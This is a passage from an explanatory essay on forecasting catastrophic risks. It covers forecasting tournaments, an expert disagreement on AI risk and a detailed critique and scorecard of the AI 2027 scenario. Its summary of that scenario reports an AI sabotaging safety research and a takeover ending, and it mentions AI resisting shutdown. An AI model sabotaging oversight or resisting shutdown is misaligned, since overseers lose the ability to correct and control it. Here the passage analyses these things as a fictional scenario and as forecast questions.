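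The forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. The forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods, as people often do. A steady risk of 10% every five years comes to 41% over 25 years.

In 1997, experts on nuclear proliferation gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, compared with 13% from the other forecasters. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the experts would have scored worse if there had been a nuclear war. Both groups thought a decade without nuclear use was the most likely outcome, so the fact that it happened is weak evidence about which estimate was closer to the true risk.

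#### What training can do

Short training improves ordinary political forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies. Researchers randomly assigned some participants to less than an hour of training, which taught them, among other things, to start from base rates and avoid common biases. The trained participants' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained participants.

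Chang and colleagues illustrate why base rates are useful with the American claim, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that the country had weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of all countries had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and about 17% of those in the Middle East. Chang and colleagues found no record that analysts had considered such figures before making a confident judgment. A base rate would have given the analysts a reason to ask how strong their evidence was, though it wouldn't have settled the matter, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and so wasn't a typical country.

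*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found that working in teams also helped in the first two years of that tournament. The top 2% of forecasters, called *superforecasters*, did even better when they worked together. But the questions stayed open for only 102 days on average. Nobody has shown that these gains carry over to events nine years away, and an improvement of 6% to 11% is small compared with a 400-fold range.

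#### Experts and superforecasters on existential risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group moved the other much in four months of discussion, even though participants could earn money for persuading others.

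Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when events won't soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, which fits this explanation but would also fit a sincere belief that the danger comes late. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the two groups largely agreed where there was clear past data, as with global warming, and disagreed about things that had never happened. In the running example, forecasters should therefore find it easier to agree on how often wars begin than on what an AI-caused slump would do.

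By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This is a reason to be wary of very low estimates for the first link, although faster AI progress wouldn't necessarily cause a slump.

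Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. Combining their forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long term than people who did badly, so these results can't show whose estimates of extinction to trust.

#### Why two sides stayed far apart on AI

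In April and May 2023 Josh Rosenberg and others at the institute tried an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity couldn't recover. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even the worried group's drop was partly due to outside events, since three of the six members who lowered their estimates cited the growing attention politicians and the public were paying to AI risk.

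Rosenberg and his colleagues tested several explanations for this:

- Lack of effort was not the main problem. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, and each side could summarize the other's arguments well.
- Different expectations for the next few years explained little. One of the best questions they found was whether testers would conclude before 2030 that AI systems could operate by themselves and resist attempts to shut them down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.
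- Different expectations for the long run explained more. The groups disagreed about when AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, and how well society would respond. Asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, they gave similar answers, 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the worried group.
- They also started from different pictures of the world. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics thought were of little use for forecasting.

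Two readers of the running example could accept all the same evidence and still disagree in that last way. One might trust the product of the links' probabilities, while the other trusts the base rate and ignores the chain. More detail about each link won't settle this, which is another reason to report both figures.

It isn't unusual for such projects to leave a disagreement unresolved. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

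The choice of mean matters again when combining two such groups. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean is 1.5%. Someone who thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average, and someone who thinks the skeptics are nine times as likely to be right should use a weighted average, which is about 2%.

### Should anyone state a number at all?

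Some people would rather give no number. We have no large sample of AI-caused crises from which to count how many led to world war, so a figure like 0.3% looks more scientific than it is, and people may repeat it without its range or assumptions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a paper by three leading forecasting researchers, says that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes slowly and good short-term indicators are hard to find.

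The best evidence for this position comes from a survey of the public for the 2022 tournament. People gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for a percentage. An answer that changes so much with the format can't reflect a settled belief. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but the tournament didn't test this.

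The usual reply is that people who have to make a decision can't avoid estimating. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers, who also had no large set of trials to draw on, had warned against launching it. When doing nothing is one of the options, somebody has to work with rough and disputed probabilities. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger adds that officials debating these risks already rely on unstated forecasts, and that writing the forecasts down lets others see where they disagree.

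The reply is convincing about decisions, but it doesn't justify false precision. Someone who calls the running example "not worth worrying about" has also made an estimate, and its vagueness makes it harder to correct. Someone who still won't give a figure can make a comparison, such as that the chain is much less likely than a world war by some other route. Giving the answer as both 0.3% and roughly 1 in 300 guards against the format affecting how readers judge it.

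The exact figure often matters less than people assume when they argue over it. *a case for nuanced risk assessment* says that policymakers should focus on the warning signs of a catastrophe and on how much risk they are willing to accept. A finance ministry might want a plan for supporting displaced workers whether the chance of world war by this path is 0.03% or 0.3%, because a slump would do enough harm by itself to justify the plan. But the difference would matter to a defense ministry deciding whether to spend money on preventing this path or a more likely one.

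## Using a published scenario and scoring it as events unfold

A finance ministry can learn from a scenario that has a 0.3% chance of coming true, as long as it doesn't treat the scenario as a forecast. For instance, officials can test a plan by picking one week of the slump in the running example and asking who would send money to displaced workers, from which budget, and whether it would arrive before people missed their mortgage payments. In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, called for this sort of concrete stress test for AI policy proposals. A plan that works in one story may fail in another, so it makes sense to test it against several that go wrong in different ways.

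The group's own scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is the best-known one about AI. It begins in mid-2025 with unreliable AI agents. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its research, and by early 2027 its AI can do almost all of its programming. China steals the model. Over the rest of the year the AI improves itself until it far surpasses the best humans at every intellectual task. Employees find signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other they slow down and switch to a safer way of building AI, and humanity survives.

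Writing a scenario can expose assumptions that are left unstated in a general argument. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland describes trying to write an ending that would go well even if a pause of two or three months wasn't enough to make AI safe. The team couldn't find political assumptions for it that seemed realistic. They may simply have lacked imagination, but anyone who proposes a longer pause still needs to explain how it could happen politically.

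A story with specific dates also gives readers early signs to watch for. For the end of 2026, these included a leading AI company with $55 billion in annual revenue and AI that made software research 1.9 times as fast.

### Why a path of likely steps runs too fast

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and did it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and got comments from more than 100 people.

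Repeatedly choosing the most plausible next event doesn't produce the most plausible future. Lifland gives the example of a startling event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include it, yet it has a 52% chance of happening at least once over two years. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more surprises, though each one would have been easy for critics to attack.

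This way of writing also distorts timing, because a step can finish only a little early but can be very late. Suppose each step in a story has a 20% chance of taking 3 months, 40% of taking 6, 25% of taking 12 and 15% of taking 24. A writer who gives each of four steps its most likely length gets a two-year story. But if the delays are unrelated, the four steps take just over three years on average and have a 19% chance of finishing within two.

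The date in *AI 2027* also reflects when the team began writing. In early 2024, Kokotajlo thought AI had about an even chance of reaching the story's main milestone by 2027. His estimate had moved later by the time they published, but changing the dates would have meant a lot of rewriting, and the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

### Criticisms and replies

The website calls *AI 2027* a "research-backed AI scenario forecast" and links to detailed models. Critics objected that this made the story look like a result of the models. Lifland's account partly supports the critics. The team estimated computing power early and built those figures into the story. But it did not finish its models of when powerful AI would arrive until later, and it used them mainly to explain its reasoning.

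Critics also attacked the assumption that progress would keep accelerating. One model used AI's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In one version, the time horizon began at 15 minutes and first doubled after 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to

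4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months,

so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years. It would do so on the same date if it had started at a nanosecond. With a constant doubling time, 45 months would allow ten doublings and a time horizon of 256 hours, or about six working weeks. The result therefore depends heavily on the 10%, and the original model treated that number as certain.

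Two arguments support expecting some acceleration, but neither implies this particular curve. Going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks, and AI that helps with research can speed up its own development.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagree strongly about acceleration. They now also extrapolate company revenue and *coding uplift*, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 and guessed that AI could replace programmers when it reached 20. He expected the excess above 1 to double every five months. That excess would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Readers can easily substitute their own numbers,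 though the evidence for today's uplift ranges from 1.04 to 4.

The third criticism was false precision, because a story with a date on every event looks more certain than its authors are. Lifland, for example, thought the goals they gave the AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. He also expected AI to match the best programmers in 2030, later than the team's model estimate of December 2028, because he assumed the model contained mistakes he hadn't found.

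The title didn't reflect that doubt, and some press reports compared 2027 with Kokotajlo's later median, which exaggerated how much he had changed his mind. In January 2026 the team objected to this in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but admitted that they hadn't reported their earlier medians "very prominently". In November 2025 they had added a note to the website, which should have been there from the start, saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later.

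### How the predictions have fared

The table combines AI Futures Project's grades for 2025, from *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), with its grades for mid-2026, from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents sold as personal assistants struggle to win users in 2025. | They struggled. | Right |
| Coding agents start to transform programming in 2025. | They did. | Right |
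| The best AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025. | 74.5% | Late |
| The leading company's annual revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025. | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Its valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025. | It did in October. | Four months late |
| It is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025. | 0–2 months | Wrong |
| The best Chinese AI is about six months behind in mid-2026. | About four months on one index | Roughly right |
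| China brings its AI projects together by mid-2026. | It hadn't. | Wrong so far |
| The leading company can resist criminal hackers and disloyal employees by mid-2026. | Probably not, since AI agents could still defeat its security | Behind |
| AI becomes much more important to the public. | The chosen survey showed no change. | Biggest miss, though the survey may be a poor measure |

In February the team concluded that events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace, so a year of the story would take about 18 months. In August it put the pace at 70–90%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the August figure left out some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores that had lagged. The February figure was also an average across categories of prediction, and averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%.

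Independent reviewers reached broadly similar conclusions. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written six months after publication, found that the mid-2025 predictions had come true about a month late, and noted that these were the easiest to check. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported that consumer agents had disappointed while coding agents had improved enormously.

In April 2026, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* counted 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track, and 4 as behind. The other 22 were still emerging or not yet testable, and excluding them raises the success rate to 87%. One prediction came true about a year early, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws by itself.

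The wrong predictions tend to be about politics and society. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are roughly on track, but that the one about China centralizing its AI companies failed. In a scenario written in 2021, Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that reason in writing and then act as agents, but wrongly expected a huge surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps. The last two links in the running example depend on what governments do, so a forecaster's success in predicting AI's abilities is little reason to trust the same person's forecast of a war.

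Comparing a forecast with its rivals also helps. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts of the previous 18 months and found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. A story that predicts events somewhat too early may still be more accurate than a forecast of hardly any change.

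### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do all of a company's coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By August their medians for a similar milestone were November 2027 and January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds again after a report from METR, an organization that measures AI's abilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that this put AI's effect on progress five months ahead of the story. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect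 by November below 4%. All of them now think that AI able to replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down.

AI's effect on research had received one of the worst scores in the August grading, so the overall pace depended partly on something nobody could measure well. METR's estimate is also uncertain, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees that the forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

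### How to score a scenario

1. **Fix the wording in advance.** In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster gave AI about an 80% chance of playing Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. An AI finished Pokémon Red in May but took about 112,000 steps, so the verdict depends on what "as well as" means. The author's confidence needs to be clear too. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks what probability Anthropic was giving its prediction, because some of its statements sounded more confident than others.

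2. **Score each link separately.** Job losses caused by AI would count in favor of the Citrini memo's first step, but not its financial crash. For each link, the assessor should also write down what someone who doubts the story would expect.

3. **Separate timing from direction.** The $500 billion valuation was late, but events were moving the way the story described. China's AI companies were still competing with one another, so that prediction was wrong about the direction, at least so far. Combining the two into one "pace" would hide the difference.

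4. **Choose the scoring rule before seeing the results.** The State of AI Report, which publishes predictions every year and grades them the next, has had 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a 48% success rate, or 57% if partial hits count as half. Old predictions should stay in the total, especially the wrong ones.

5. **Say what would change each verdict.** *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades another AI forecast, does this for every prediction it covers. It makes it harder to explain away bad news later.

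6. **Don't give the ending credit for easy early links.** Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the story's view of the world is right. The story gives an early event a 90% chance, and the doubters give it 80%. If the event happens, the reader should raise the 10% only to 11%. If the doubters had given the event 20%, the reader should go to 33%.

Some skeptics of *AI 2027* expected much the same technical progress until about 2027, so the scenario's success in predicting 2025 does little to show who is right. It is even weaker evidence about whether AI would kill almost everyone in 2030.

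### Updating after the first link

In the earlier four-link example, where each link has a 70% chance in a fragile world and a 10% chance in a stable one, the first link raises the probability that the world is fragile from 20% to 64%. The probability that the other three links also happen is then

0.64 × 0.7³ + 0.36 × 0.1³ = 0.22.

Someone who treats the links as independent would instead cube the average chance of 22% per link and get about 1%. Updating can't correct this error, because both assessors should multiply their original estimate for the whole story by the same 4.5, which takes one from 4.8% to 22% and the other from 0.23% to 1%.

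If the first link doesn't happen by its deadline, the chance that the world is fragile falls from 20% to 8%. An assessor who raises the estimate after every bad event should also lower it after a quiet period.

The first event is no evidence of fragility if it was just as likely in a stable world as in a fragile one. In that case the 20% shouldn't change, and the chance of the other three links is about 7%. One test for an AI-caused crisis is which countries it hits. If countries with sound banks and friendly neighbors suffer as much as countries with weak banks and hostile neighbors, the crisis is only weak evidence about whether the world is fragile.

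The response to the crisis is further evidence of whether the world is fragile. Suppose governments quickly agree on a joint rescue, which is four times as likely in a stable world as in a fragile one. The chance that the world is fragile then falls from 64% to 30%, and the chance of the remaining links falls from 22% to about 10%. It is best to choose such signs before the crisis, because afterward almost any bank failure can look like proof of fragility.

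In the running example, a crisis would raise the middle estimate for the whole chain from 0.03% to 0.6%, which is 15% for the second link times 4% for the third. The assessor chose those two figures assuming a crisis had already happened, so raising them just because one has happened would count it twice. They should change only if the crisis differs from the one the assessor had in mind, for example because it has already set two great powers against each other.
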